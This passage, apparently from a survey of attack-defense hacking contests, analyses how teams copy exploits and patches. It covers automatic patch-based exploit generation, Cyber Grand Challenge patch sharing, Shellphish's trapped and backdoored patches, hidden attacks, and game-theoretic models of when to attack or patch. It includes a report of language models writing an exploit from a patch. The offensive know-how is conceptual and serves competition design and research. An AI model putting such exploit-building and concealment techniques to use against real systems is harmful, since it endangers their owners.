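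Logs of players' activity could settle many cases. For *Battle Ground*, Savin, Asseri and colleagues (2023) logged the commands, keystrokes and screens of people attacking practice machines on the training site Hack The Box. They did not study copying, but similar logs from an attack-defense game would show whether a player opened a recording before writing an exploit. Organisers can log an AI agent's commands in the same way. Explanations written during the event would also help. *StealthCup* (2025), a contest for testing intrusion detection systems in which teams do not attack each other, lists the times of teams' captures and write-ups with its attack data.

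Yam did not establish which team first copied PPP's justify exploit, or whether later teams copied it from PPP or from another team that had copied it. He also proposed repeating the analysis for other years. *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019) notes that recordings of the DEF CON contest are typically available online, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of his analysis.

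## Copying a patch, and finding a flaw by reading one

A team that obtains a rival's patch can run it on its own service and fix a flaw it never found. The team can also compare the patched program with the original, work out which flaw the patch fixes, and attack teams that still run the original. If the team already has an exploit for the service, it can test the exploit against the patched version and rework it if the attack fails.

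A team can run a copied patch without understanding the program. Finding the flaw by comparing the patched and original versions takes much more work, because the patch shows where the program changed but contains no input that triggers the flaw.

### From a patch to an exploit

Software companies face the same problem. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare it with the old version, which many customers are still running. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated this in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008).

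Their method relies on the fact that many patches add a check that the original program lacked. Suppose a program reads a number *n* and sets aside *n* + 2 bytes of memory. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so any sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps round, starting again from zero. If *n* is 4,294,967,295, the program sets aside a single byte and then writes far more than that into it. The patched program rejects the input unless *n* + 2 is greater than *n*. An attacker who sees this check only has to find the numbers that fail it, and the two that do, the largest 32 bits can hold, are the same ones that break the old program.

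The method has four steps:

1. A comparison tool finds the places where the two versions differ, and the system looks there for new checks.
2. The system works out which conditions an input must meet to reach the new check and fail it. These are constraints on the input bytes, like those that ShellSwap collects.
3. A solver searches for an input that meets all the conditions.
4. The system runs the original program on that input to see whether it really does something unsafe.

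Brumley and colleagues tried this on five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update, and generated exploits for all five within minutes. Some of the exploits only crashed the program or exposed information. The method works only if the patch adds a check that an input can fail. A patch that just makes a memory area bigger adds no such check, although a person can still use the comparison to see where to look.

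Language models can also find a flaw by reading a patch. In *How I Used AI to Create a Working Exploit* (2025), the security researcher Keeley reports that GPT-4 compared the old and repaired code of a remote-login library for the programming language Erlang, located the flaw and wrote an exploit. The exploit did not work at first, and Keeley had a second model, Claude, correct it. The models had source code and a public description of the flaw, which is more help than a player gets from a patched program in machine code. One success doesn't establish a success rate, and both models are now well over a year old, so the case is better evidence that the task is feasible than of how well current models do it.

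### The patch rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge

The 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge is the best-documented game in which players could download each other's patches. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) required the competing systems to find, prove and fix flaws in unfamiliar programs without human help. Seven systems played in the final, which lasted 95 rounds according to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), by the third-place Team Shellphish, or 96 according to *House Rules* (2018), by the scoring designers Price, Zhivich and colleagues.

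The organisers used 82 services over the day, with at most 30 in play at once. They ran the services on a simple operating system built for the contest to make the task manageable for machines. An exploit had to crash the service in a controlled way or make it reveal four bytes of secret data, rather than steal a flag. The systems submitted their exploits and patches to the organisers, who launched the exploits and installed the patches.

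For each service, a team's points for the round were the product of three numbers:

points = availability × security × attack

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke functions or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if nobody broke into the service and 1 if anyone did. The attack number was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the team broke into through that service. A team that did nothing therefore earned 2 points for a service if nobody broke into it and 1 point if anyone did, out of a maximum of 4.

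The organisers gave every team access to every rival's patches and network filters, a practice they called consensus evaluation. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), a team submitted a patch in one round. In the next round, its service was down and scored zero, while rivals could download the patch. The patch went into service in the round after that. Exploits went out in the round after submission.

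The table applies these rules to a rival that reacts as fast as possible, with *n* as the round in which the first team submits its patch:

| Round | Team with the new patch | Rival that copies the patch | Rival that builds an exploit from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | Submits the patch | | |
| *n* + 1 | Service down, patch visible | Downloads the patch and submits it | Downloads the patch and submits an exploit |
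| *n* + 2 | Patch in service | Service down | Organisers launch the exploit |
| *n* + 3 | | Copy in service | Exploit continues |

The organisers launched no attacks against a service that was down, so a rival that copied the patch at once would have escaped even the fastest exploit built from it. Teams that waited, or did not patch, would have been open to attack from round *n* + 2. Rounds lasted at least four minutes, so a system that took longer than that to build its exploit would have given rivals more time to copy the patch.

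The same timetable helped a team that already had an exploit. The team could download a new patch, test the exploit against it, then adapt the exploit and submit it in time for the first round in which the patch was running. Teams could also send a different exploit to each opponent.

According to Team Shellphish, the organisers made patches visible to discourage ones that relied on obscurity. Such patches had worked very well in the qualifying round a year earlier. Attackers could not see them then, and the organisers tested patched programs with exploits written for the originals. Shellphish had a tool that inserted unused space between a program's variables. This moved the data but left the flaw in place, so many exploits written for the original would fail. In the final, an attacker could download such a patch, measure the new distances and correct the exploit.

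The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), adopted the format for that year's DEF CON final, which human teams played. Their blog post *cgc glossary* calls the sharing of patches and filters "the big change". A worked example in LegitBS (2016) shows why a team might copy a patch even if it could write its own. One team, Psychoholics, has already fixed the flaw in a version it is still working on, but it takes the patch of another team, Milliways, because that patch is also smaller and faster and the score rewards efficiency.

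### What the machines did with each other's patches

Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, ran only a quick analysis on its rivals' patches. If a patch had only moved things around in memory, the system adjusted its exploit to the new positions. It kept its more thorough analysis for the original programs, because a patch could contain code that crashed or overloaded the analysis tools. Shellphish knew of no other team that had risked a more thorough analysis of rivals' patches.

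Some systems did examine patches closely enough to find a flaw, however. Price and colleagues report that one team had planted a decoy in most of its patches, an obvious flaw of the kind that lets a long input spill into neighbouring memory. The flaw looked easy to exploit in common analysis tools, but no input could reach it on the competition machines, because the decoy used a processor instruction that behaved differently there. Several opposing teams submitted exploits for the decoy, none of which could work.

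This does not necessarily contradict Shellphish's account, since the decoy was easy to find and a light automated search of the patch may have been enough. It does show that several systems searched rivals' patches for new flaws, but Price and colleagues found no evidence that any of them exploited a flaw that a rival had introduced by accident.

Neither account shows whether any system used a patch to find a flaw in the original program. A team that attacked a service soon after a rival patched it might have found the flaw by reading the patch, or might already have been working on it.

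The evidence on outright copying is also incomplete. Several teams told the organisers after the event that they had put back doors in their patches, and Price and colleagues state that nobody reused any service containing one. Someone may still have copied a patch without a back door. In a 2017 message to the Dailydave mailing list, Chris Eagle, one of the scoring designers, pointed readers to the files the organisers had released from each round. A researcher could search the submissions for identical patches from different teams, though this would miss any patch that the copying team had altered.

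Teams had reasons not to copy patches. They knew that rivals might set traps, and installing a copied patch took a service down for a round, just as installing their own did. Some teams also decided in advance to replace each service at most once. One team replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them, and went back to the original program if the patch performed badly. It never tried a second patch, so it never switched to a better one from a rival.

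### Shellphish's trapped patches

Before the final, one team asked DARPA whether rivals would be allowed to reuse parts of its patches, and DARPA answered "Yes". Another team had noticed in the qualifying round that some teams' patches disrupted its analysis software, and it asked for protection against this in the final. DARPA refused, and the agreement the teams had signed explicitly allowed such effects.

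Shellphish prepared for rivals to copy and analyze its patches. According to the team, the patches contained code to detect two common tools for running and observing programs. They also contained code that rewrote itself while running, which is very hard to follow with symbolic execution, and code that multiplied the paths through the program until an analysis ran out of time or memory.

One trap used a previously unknown bug in QEMU, a free program that imitates a computer's processor. The patch performed a calculation on an unusual kind of number, which made QEMU hang forever. Real processors handled the calculation normally, so the service still worked in the game. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trap also froze the organisers' display for the audience while it was showing an attempted attack on one of Shellphish's patches.

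Other traps were meant to waste attackers' time. The patched program sent its secret data to an output channel that did not lead to the network, and a system that didn't check where the output went might have treated this as a leak it could exploit. The patches also contained a fake back door that seemed to let an attacker choose which code the program ran next, but it was useless because it first scrambled the attacker's values with a random number.

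The real back door was meant to let Shellphish attack rivals that copied the patch. To open it, someone had to send a certain four-byte sequence and then answer a mathematical puzzle. There were 524,288 possible puzzles, and Shellphish could work out all the answers before the game. An opponent without those answers would need about four billion guesses on average, within a time limit that Team Shellphish gives as ten seconds. In its slides at DEF CON that week, Shellphish (2016) admitted that this protection was not cryptographically secure but judged it good enough against automatic systems.

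A back door like this could earn points for the patch's author when a rival copies the patch. Suppose the back door is the only way attackers can get into the rival's service. Once the author uses it, the rival's score for the service falls from 2 points a round to 1. If the author has no other successful attack on that service, its own score rises from 2 to about 2.33. The author's own service contains the back door too, so its safety depends on the puzzle keeping rivals out.

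The designers had expected this. Price and colleagues write that some teams had worried about competitors "free-riding" on their patches, and that a back door discourages it. Such a trap can deter copying even if it catches no one, because a team that suspects one has to inspect the patch before running it. Inspecting the patch takes time and exposes the team's tools to the author's other traps.

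DARPA also had to consider that entrants could cheat by planting flaws. A dishonest entrant could register extra teams under other names and have them submit patches with secret flaws that only its main team knew how to exploit. The main team would then score points for attacks that required no skill. DARPA gives this as a reason why the qualifying round, which was open to many entrants, did not award more points for an exploit that worked against more patched programs. In the final, which had seven known teams, the score did rise with the number of victims.

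### What can go wrong with a borrowed patch

A team can lose points by copying even a patch written in good faith. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a perfectly secure service whose patch cut availability to one half earned 0.5 (availability) × 2 (security) = 1 point a round, the same as an unpatched service that someone broke into every round. Teams could add 5% to running time or memory use without a penalty, but the services were so small that one extra block of memory could exceed this limit.

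A team copying a patch could not easily check in advance how it would affect performance. The organisers told each team how its own patches performed, but not how its rivals' did. Local tests were also unreliable. Shellphish found that its own measurements of slowdown differed from the official ones by about ten percentage points, twice the slowdown allowed without penalty. A copier also could not assume that the patch's author had tested it. During the final, Mechanical Phish checked only that a patched program did not crash on a few fixed inputs.

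A bad patch could also harm other services, because all of a team's services shared one machine. Price and colleagues found that at least two teams had significantly slowed their own services with faulty patches. When this reduced the availability of services that were working perfectly, one system attributed the drop to those services' patches and removed them.

But a borrowed patch could make a service faster. The organisers had padded every program with an unneeded document and a calculation that read through it. Teams learned to remove both, which saved enough time and memory to offset the overhead of extra defenses. Shellphish also optimised the code, and many of its patches added no overall performance overhead. Such patches would have been attractive to copy if rivals could have trusted them.

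A patch may close one flaw and leave another. Eagle reported in his Dailydave message that teams had proved flaws in 20 of the 82 services, and that in at least five of those, teams had found flaws the organisers had not intended. A patch for the intended flaw might have left the accidental one open. Shellphish's general defenses also had a known gap, since none of them stopped an overflow that went from one variable into the next and no further. If several teams had copied the same incomplete patch, one exploit for the remaining flaw could have worked against all of them.

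No team proved a flaw in the other 62 services, which were the majority, so a team that copied a patch for one of them would have lost the 2 points for the round of downtime without improving its security. Original patches caused the same loss. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that Shellphish later calculated it would have won the contest with a more selective patching policy.

### A leaked attack and a leaked patch

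An attack gives its victims an input that works, at least against their own copy of the service, and they may be able to reuse it against other teams after changing a few details. When the organisers publish a team's patch, every player gets the altered program, including players that team never attacked, but anyone who wants an exploit still has to build one. The team can't limit who sees its patch, as an attacker can limit a leak by choosing few victims.

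A successful attack is also better evidence of a flaw than a patch, which may not address any flaw its author knows about. Mechanical Phish added general defenses throughout a program, such as scrambling the addresses where execution resumes after each subroutine. Shellphish had planned patches for specific flaws but never fully implemented them for the final. Mechanical Phish also submitted patches as soon as it produced them, whether or not it had an exploit. A rival comparing one of these patches with the original would have found changes in many places and little sign of which ones mattered.

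The designers hoped for narrow repairs, which is partly why they penalised slow programs. But narrow repairs reveal the most to a rival who reads them. If a patch changes one check in one function, the rival knows almost exactly where to look for the flaw, as in the example of the number that wraps round.

A team can also use both leaks together by replaying a recorded attack on a private machine against each patch its rivals have published, and rejecting the patches that fail to stop it. The team can then choose a patch that stops the attack even if it doesn't understand the flaw, though the patched program could still contain a back door or a second flaw.

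## Concealing exploits and limiting what players can see

Teams that discover flaws themselves earn less once rivals copy their exploits, so many try to hide their attacks. How well this works depends partly on the organisers, who decide which recordings players get and when.

### How attackers hide, and what it costs them

An attacker can scramble an exploit or bury it in meaningless input. This slows down a victim who studies the recording but doesn't stop them, because the exploit still works when they run it on their private copy of the service. Scrambling also takes the attacker time, and each added layer can fail. According to SRLabs, many teams at the 2025 DEF CON final had special tools for scrambling exploits.

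A recording can help even a team that does not fully understand it. One service at that final was a virtual jukebox that played uploaded songs to simulated devices, including a laptop. The SRLabs player's team, Friendly Maltese Citizens, had spotted a flaw in the laptop's program but could not trigger it until it tried a sound file from another team's attack. The players learned only after the contest that certain sounds disturbed the simulated hard disk, and that 16 failed attempts to write to the disk triggered the flaw. The rest of the attack was harder to copy, so the team studied how it worked and wrote its own version.

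Attackers can also disguise the stolen flag. If an exploit runs the attacker's code on the victim's machine, that code can encrypt the flag before sending it. An exploit that tricks a web server into sending a file cannot do this, because the server sends the file as it is. Encryption takes little effort but may not help much. At DEF CON 22, how well teams hid their flags was only weakly related to their rank, and Yam notes that three of the top five sent over 99% of their flags unencrypted. An encrypted reply also stands out if the service normally sends readable text.

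If an attacker splits an attack into stages, as PPP did with its planted link, no single connection contains the whole exploit. But the attack fails if any stage fails. With three stages that each succeed nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds 73% of the time. A victim that keeps its recordings can also search backwards for the earlier stages. If it finds and deletes whatever the attacker planted, the attacker has to start again.

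Some attackers might send decoys, which are connections that look like attacks but do nothing. The victim can identify them by running each one against its own copy of the service, since only the real exploit will produce a flag. Decoys therefore work best if they arrive faster than the victim can test them. Organisers can prevent this by limiting how many connections per second one team can open to another, as the router that Trickel and colleagues built for iCTF did.

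A team can also try to conceal an exploit from some rivals by not attacking them. If each team sees only its own traffic, the spared rivals can't record the exploit, but the attacker gives up one flag per round for each of them. The protection may not last, because a victim that copies the exploit can use it on the spared teams, which can then record it too.

Attacking the same victims less often sacrifices fewer points, because one success per round is enough. Yam found little correlation between the number of exploits a team launched per round and its final standing. Some games allow longer gaps between attacks. Kosovo Team 4 (2026) describes that year's CyberChallenge.IT, a European contest with about 84 teams, where rounds lasted two minutes and flags stayed valid for five rounds. If a service kept its older flags, a team could break in once every ten minutes and still collect them all.

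A team that holds its exploit back entirely gives victims nothing to record, but it loses points in every round it waits. It may also lose the chance to use the exploit if a rival finds the same flaw or the victims patch it.

None of this protects the attacker's own computers. Yam found that some teams at DEF CON 22 attacked the machines their rivals were working on, where a successful intruder could steal exploits directly.

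### What each rule rewards

When organisers restrict what players can see, they also change which skills earn points:

| Rule | Skill it rewards | Skill it removes or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Release recordings after a short delay | Finding a flaw before anyone else | Responding to an attack at once |
| Withhold a service's recordings until late in its life | Taking unfamiliar programs apart | Spotting attacks in one's own traffic |
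| Show each team only its own traffic | Choosing whom to attack | Learning from attacks on other teams |
| Hide who sent the traffic | Recognising an attack by its content | Identifying and blocking particular rivals |
| Mix dummy flags with real ones | Knowing how the service normally behaves | Finding thefts with a simple search |
| Launch the attacks for the teams | Writing exploits that run unattended | Automating and timing attacks |
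| Give each team a separate target | Breaking in | Defending, and copying of any kind |

Organisers must control the machines to enforce some of these rules. On Trickel and colleagues' platform, each team fully controlled its own machine and could have recorded incoming attacks itself, so delaying the official recordings would have achieved little.

### Late recordings at DEF CON

The group Order of the Overflow, which ran the DEF CON contest from 2018 to 2021, at first withheld traffic recordings. Its 2018 rules, in *A New Order for a New Era*, gave each service a colour. A service was green until someone exploited it, then yellow. It turned orange once several teams had exploited it heavily or play on it had settled, and the organisers released its traffic only after that. They also ran all the service machines, so victims could not record the traffic themselves.

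The organisers wanted players to "spend less time ripping exploits off the wire". Order of the Overflow (2019) kept the rule for the next final.

Players could still learn something without the recordings. If a service was yellow, at least one team had a working exploit for it, so the others knew the service was worth studying. During the first two days in 2019, the organisers also gave players most of the data on game events, after a delay.

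### Half points for a hidden attack

By 2020 the organisers thought releasing the recordings late had a drawback. Order of the Overflow (2020) wrote that replay in traditional contests had often come to depend on tools instead of people studying the network. But under the new rules, traffic often arrived when a service was almost finished, and network analysis mattered much less.

In the 2020 final, every service had a second port, called a stealth port. Victims could immediately see traffic sent to the normal port but never saw traffic sent to the stealth port. An attacker who sent anything to a victim's stealth port got half a point for that flag that round instead of a whole one, so a team could not hide its exploit there and then fetch the flag through the normal port for a full point.

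With sixteen teams playing, a team that could steal a flag from each of its 15 rivals through one service earned 15 points a round if it attacked openly, or 7.5 if it hid its attacks. The organisers also closed a service once any team had stolen 600 flags from it, which took 40 rounds at 15 flags a round. A team that hid every attack would finish with 300 points from the service, which it could have earned openly in 20 rounds. Hiding therefore made sense mainly if victims would otherwise patch within 20 rounds, or if the team was worried about how much its rivals would gain by copying the attack.

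In the first half of the contest, teams hid almost all their attacks. Later they seemed to decide whether to hide an attack based on whether the victim was ahead of them on the scoreboard, whether it was good enough at network analysis to notice the attack, and how soon the service would close.

Hidden attacks were especially hard on defenders when a flaw was difficult to find but easy to exploit. Victims normally see such an attack in their traffic and fix the flaw, but when the attack was hidden, each team had to find the flaw by reverse-engineering the program. In earlier years, a single exploit like this had sometimes given one team a runaway lead. The 600-flag limit stopped that, but it also closed some services before players had explored their later stages. The organisers suggested that future games allow some stealth while preventing attacks of this kind.

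Order of the Overflow (2021) kept the stealth ports at half points and anonymised the recordings that players received during the game. But players got a nearly complete history of the game after a short delay, so a team may have been able to match a theft to a recording and work out who had attacked it.

The Nautilus Institute ran the next finals, from 2022 to 2025. Replay was common again by 2025, when many teams used a captured exploit on the first stage of the jukebox service. According to UBC (2026), the Benevolent Bureau of Birds then took over. The Korean reporter 이, in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*, writes that teams could use AI without restriction in the 2026 final, but does not mention what traffic they could see. If AI agents can adapt recorded exploits faster than people can, a fixed delay in releasing the recordings will protect the first attacker for less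 time, but withholding them altogether would still work.

### Hiding the flag among dummies

The iCTF organisers made thefts harder to spot in the traffic. In Vigna and colleagues' example, a small social network stores a status for each of many users, but only one status is the active flag at any time. Attackers learn which user to target, but the defending team does not, so it has to protect every status. The scorebot also stores and reads dummy flags at random times.

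A defender that searches its outgoing traffic for flags will find harmless requests as well as thefts. If it blocks them all, the service fails the organisers' checks.

CyberChallenge.IT seems to have made flags much easier to search for. Every flag in 2026 was 31 capital letters or digits followed by an equals sign, so a team could look for that pattern.

Attackers can leave evidence on their victims' machines as well as in network traffic. At DEF CON 22, raon_ASRT left a script on its victims' machines, where another intruder might have found it. In 2020, Order of the Overflow ran many services in 256 copies each, so that each pair of the 16 teams used a separate copy. It did this to stop teams from interfering with each other, but the separate copies would also have kept an attacker from finding tools that others had left behind.

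### When organisers launch the attacks

In the editions of iCTF where the organisers launched the exploits, teams could not connect to each other directly. The Overseers Collective's *DEF CON CTF Proposal*, a 2025 bid to run the DEF CON contest, described a similar setup in which teams would upload exploits to a controlled environment with the same execution and networking conditions for everyone.

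If the organisers launch the exploits, a victim can still record them unless the organisers also withhold the traffic. But the attacker loses some ways of hiding an exploit, such as choosing exactly when it runs or adjusting the attack halfway through. The organisers also get a timestamped copy of every exploit, which would make copying much easier to study than it was at DEF CON 22.

The 2008 iCTF went furthest in keeping exploits hidden from rival teams. *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions*, by Childers, Boe and colleagues, describes how the organisers built 39 identical networks of four machines, one for each team to attack. Teams did not attack each other, so they had no rival exploits to record and no services of their own to defend. The organisers wanted to know how each break-in was done, so teams had to submit a written report on each one. A judge read the reports by hand,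 which caused problems during the event.

### Should copying earn points?

In 2018, Order of the Overflow discouraged players from extracting exploits from network traffic, but in 2020 it wanted to revive "the mastery of one's own network" without making original exploits less valuable.

One argument for rewarding copying is that finding an unknown attack in live traffic is a defensive skill. It takes preparation and good tools, and a team that can do it will patch sooner. Josh Wang, a DEF CON finalist quoted by Georgia Tech, likes attack-defense games for "rewarding good competitor infrastructure and tooling", although he doesn't mention replay. Copying also limits how far one team can pull ahead with a single discovery, as the trouble with hidden attacks in 2020 showed.

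The argument against allowing replayed exploits is that a team can score with an exploit it could not have written. The first stage of the jukebox service required knowledge of audio modulation. Nobody at Friendly Maltese Citizens knew enough about it to write an exploit quickly, so the team replayed one it had captured. The points it earned are evidence that it could read its traffic, but only weak evidence that it could find or exploit the flaw. Replaying also reduces the reward for the team that wrote the exploit, at least where teams share the points for a flag or compete for rank.

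The second stage is harder to classify. The captured sound file gave Friendly Maltese Citizens an essential piece of their exploit, but the players still had to understand the attack and build most of the exploit themselves.

Copying can help strong teams as well as weak ones. PPP searched its traffic for unknown flaws in years when it won. If teams in 2020 did consider a victim's ability to analyse traffic before deciding whether to hide an exploit, they thought some rivals were much better at it than others.

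Organisers could try to reward detection without rewarding replay, but a recording that helps a team patch its own service also gives it an exploit to use on others. They could forbid replay but would struggle to enforce the ban against a team that had rewritten the exploit.

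## When to attack, hold back or patch if each move can be copied

Under any visibility rules, a team that finds a flaw has to decide whether to attack, patch or hold back. If it attacks, the victim may capture the exploit. If it patches and rivals can see the patch, they may work out the flaw from it. If it holds back, it reveals nothing, but a rival may find the same flaw in the meantime.

In *How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues modeled this choice as a mathematical game that a computer can solve. The paper is mainly about conflict between countries, but it covers both exploit capture and patch-based exploit generation, and they tested the model on the Cyber Grand Challenge. Four of the six authors had also built ShellSwap. The paper won a best-paper competition held by the US National Security Agency, according to ASU News' *Changing the game* (2019).

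### States, actions and skills

Two players compete over a single flaw for a fixed number of rounds. Each player either knows the flaw or doesn't. Bao and colleagues assume that a player who knows the flaw also has a working exploit.

A player that does not know the flaw can only do nothing, while one that knows it can attack, patch, or stockpile, which means saving the exploit for later. Patching releases the repair to both players, who then start installing it on their machines. Installation takes time because a country may have thousands of machines. Once a patch is out, the only choice left is whether to attack.

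Five parameters describe each player's skills and what it gains by attacking:

| Symbol | Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Discovery | Chance of finding the flaw independently in a given round |
| *q* | Replay | Chance of capturing an exploit from an attack, ready for use in the next round |
| *h* | Patching | Share of the player's vulnerable machines that it has patched by a given round after the release |
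| *δ* | Patch-based exploit delay | Rounds the player needs to build an exploit from a released patch |
| *u* | Attack value | Points the player gains by attacking for one round |

Both players know all these values, but neither knows for certain whether the other has found the flaw. Whatever one player gains, the other loses. Before anyone releases a patch, player 1's points for a round are:

| | Player 2 waits or stockpiles | Player 2 attacks | Player 2 patches |
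|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits or stockpiles** | 0 | −*u*₂ | 0 |
| **Player 1 attacks** | *u*₁ | *u*₁ − *u*₂ | 0 |
| **Player 1 patches** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the release, an attack works only on machines that the victim has not yet patched:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 0 | −*u*₂(1 − *h*₁) |
| **Player 1 attacks** | *u*₁(1 − *h*₂) | *u*₁(1 − *h*₂) − *u*₂(1 − *h*₁) |

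This table has 1 − *h*, the unpatched share, where the paper mistakenly prints *h*. The paper defines *h* as the patched share, so the printed version would make attacks worth nothing at first and most valuable once the victim had patched everything.

### How much one attack gives away

After an attack, the victim may know the flaw for either of two reasons. It captures the exploit with probability *q*. If it fails to, which has probability 1 − *q*, it may still find the flaw independently with probability *p*. The total chance that it knows the flaw is therefore

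*q* + *p*(1 − *q*).

If the attacker had stockpiled the exploit, the chance would have been *p*. The attack therefore adds *q*(1 − *p*), which is small if the victim was likely to find the flaw soon anyway. One attack raises the chance from 1% to about 90% when *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.01, but only from 80% to 84% when *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.8.

The attacker does not see whether the victim captured the exploit, so it keeps a running estimate, *b*, of the chance that the victim knows the flaw. After a round without an attack, *b* becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*). After a round with an attack, it becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

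The paper's formula for expected points appears to contain another misprint. It uses *b* as the chance that a player does not know the flaw, although the text defines *b* as the chance that the player does. The text's definition is the one that makes sense, and the later equations follow it.

### Three rounds of attack

Suppose player 1 knows a flaw and gains 2 points in each round it attacks. Player 2 would gain 20 points a round from the same flaw, perhaps because player 1 has more vulnerable machines. Player 2 captures an exploit with probability 0.9. For simplicity, nobody patches and player 2 cannot find the flaw on its own.

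If player 1 attacks in all three rounds, it earns 6 points. By the second round, player 2 has the exploit with probability 0.9, so player 1 expects to lose 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. By the third, player 2 has had two chances to capture it and has missed both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so player 1 expects to lose another 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 points, for a total expected loss of 37.8 points.

| Rounds in which player 1 attacks | Points earned | Expected loss | Net |
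|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second and third | 4 | 18 | −14 |
| All three | 6 | 37.8 | −31.8 |

Player 1 should wait until the last round to attack, when player 2 has no time left to reply. If the chance of capture, *q*, were zero, attacking in every round would earn 6 points and lose nothing. But with these values, attacking in all three rounds is the best plan only if *q* is below about 5%.

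Waiting is less safe if player 2 can find the flaw itself. If *p* is 0.5 and player 2 attacks as soon as it can, player 1 expects to lose 10 points in the second round and 15 in the third, even if it never attacks. Player 1 may then do better to release a patch, although player 2 then learns that the flaw exists.

### Finding an equilibrium

Each player's best move depends on what the other will do, so Bao and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Their program works backwards from the last round. For each choice in a round, it adds the immediate points to the value of the situation that follows. It solved games of up to 50 rounds within seconds.

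The printed algorithm picks the action with the best worst case for player 1. This gives an equilibrium only if player 2, choosing its own best worst case, would reach the same result. When the two results differ, as in rock-paper-scissors, players should randomise. The algorithm does not check for this, so the strategies it finds may not always be equilibria.

Bao and colleagues prove that after one player releases a patch, the other should attack as soon as it has an exploit, whether it already had one, captured one or built one from the patch. The player that released the patch evidently knows the flaw, so attacking it reveals nothing new. Each attack earns points as long as some of that player's machines are unpatched, and it does not put the attacker at a disadvantage later.

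The player that released the patch may still have a reason to delay attacking. If it attacks before the other player has built an exploit, the other player may capture a working one while the first player's machines are still vulnerable.

The proof holds only for two players. In a twenty-team contest, a team that builds an exploit from a rival's patch can use it against 18 other teams. Some of them may not have an exploit yet and could copy this one when they are attacked.

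### When it pays to patch first

Bao and colleagues work through two cases in which player 2 is much better at replay and has much more to gain from an attack:

| | Case 1, player 1 | Case 1, player 2 | Case 2, player 1 | Case 2, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, *p* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Replay, *q* | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attack value, *u* | 1 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Patch-based exploit delay, *δ* | 20 rounds | 20 rounds | 20 rounds | 20 rounds |
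| Patching complete after | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 10 rounds | 10 rounds |

The last row is partly a reconstruction. For player 1 in the first case, the paper gives one formula for the first two rounds and states that patching is complete from round 10, but it doesn't cover the rounds in between. Completion after two rounds fits the paper's explanation, in which player 1 finishes first. Some of the formulas for patching progress also don't fit the text, but the completion times in the table are consistent with the results.

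In the first case, player 1 does best to release a patch and attack two rounds later. If the players attacked each other before the release, player 1 would lose, because player 2 gains 20 points for each point that player 1 gains. After the release, player 1 finishes patching while some of player 2's machines are still vulnerable, and can then attack them without being attacked in return.

The length of the game affects this plan. In a two-round game, player 1 releases the patch in the first round and attacks in the second. In a longer game, it waits until the third round to attack. Bao and colleagues conclude that players are more aggressive in short games, which is consistent with the three-round example.

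In the second case, both players patch as soon as they know about the flaw, and neither attacks. If player 1 attacked, player 2 would probably capture the exploit and do ten times as much damage with it. If player 1 kept the flaw secret, player 2 might find it. Player 2 could build an exploit from player 1's patch, but that would take 20 rounds, and player 1 finishes patching in 10.

In the first of two changes to the second case, Bao and colleagues set *q* to zero for both players, and both attacked until the end of the game. They explain that attacking always earns something while waiting earns nothing, but this leaves out patching. With a 1% chance of discovery per round, player 2 is more than 10% likely to know the flaw after 11 rounds. Player 1 then expects to lose more than 2 points a round, which is more than its attacks earn, so in a long enough game it should release a patch even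 without any risk of replay.

The other change slowed player 2's patching, so that it finished after 20 rounds instead of 10. Player 1 then did better by attacking, because player 2 still had vulnerable machines after player 1 had patched all of its own. Being good at replay therefore protected player 2 only if it also patched quickly.

### The cyber-hawk result

An earlier model led to the opposite conclusion, that at least one side will always choose to attack. In this "cyber-hawk" game, from Moore, Friedman and Procaccia's *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010), two countries each choose a policy for any flaw they find. They can keep it for an attack, or defend by reporting it to the software's maker, which immediately fixes it for both.

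Country 1 finds the flaw first with probability *p*, and country 2 with probability 1 − *p*. These are also their probabilities of rediscovering a flaw the other has kept secret. When an attack succeeds, the attacker gains 1 point and the victim loses 1. If both countries find the flaw and want to attack, a parameter that Moore and colleagues call *q* determines which strikes first. This *q* is unrelated to replay.

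If both countries always defend, both score zero. Suppose country 1 attacks instead. It finds the flaw first with probability *p*, and country 2 then fails to rediscover it, also with probability *p*, in which case country 1 gains a point. If country 2 does rediscover the flaw, it reports it, and both score zero. Country 1's expected gain from switching is therefore *p*², which is positive whenever it has any chance of finding the flaw first. If it has none, country 2 gains by switching, so mutual defense is never an equilibrium.

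When the countries are equally skilled and equally quick to strike, both attack and expect to score zero. A country that switched to defense would expect to lose a quarter of a point.

In this game, a country that plans to attack risks nothing if its opponent always defends. The game ends with the first attack, so the victim cannot capture the exploit and use it against the attacker. When Bao and colleagues allow replay and further rounds, an attacker can lose more than it gains, and mutual defense becomes possible.

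Moore and colleagues also varied the chance of rediscovery. When it is high, both sides attack in fewer situations because a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret. The paper cites evidence that researchers rediscovered about 8% of Microsoft flaws before the company disclosed them. The chance is probably much higher in an attack-defense game, since every team spends hours studying the same few programs.

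### What an unused exploit is worth

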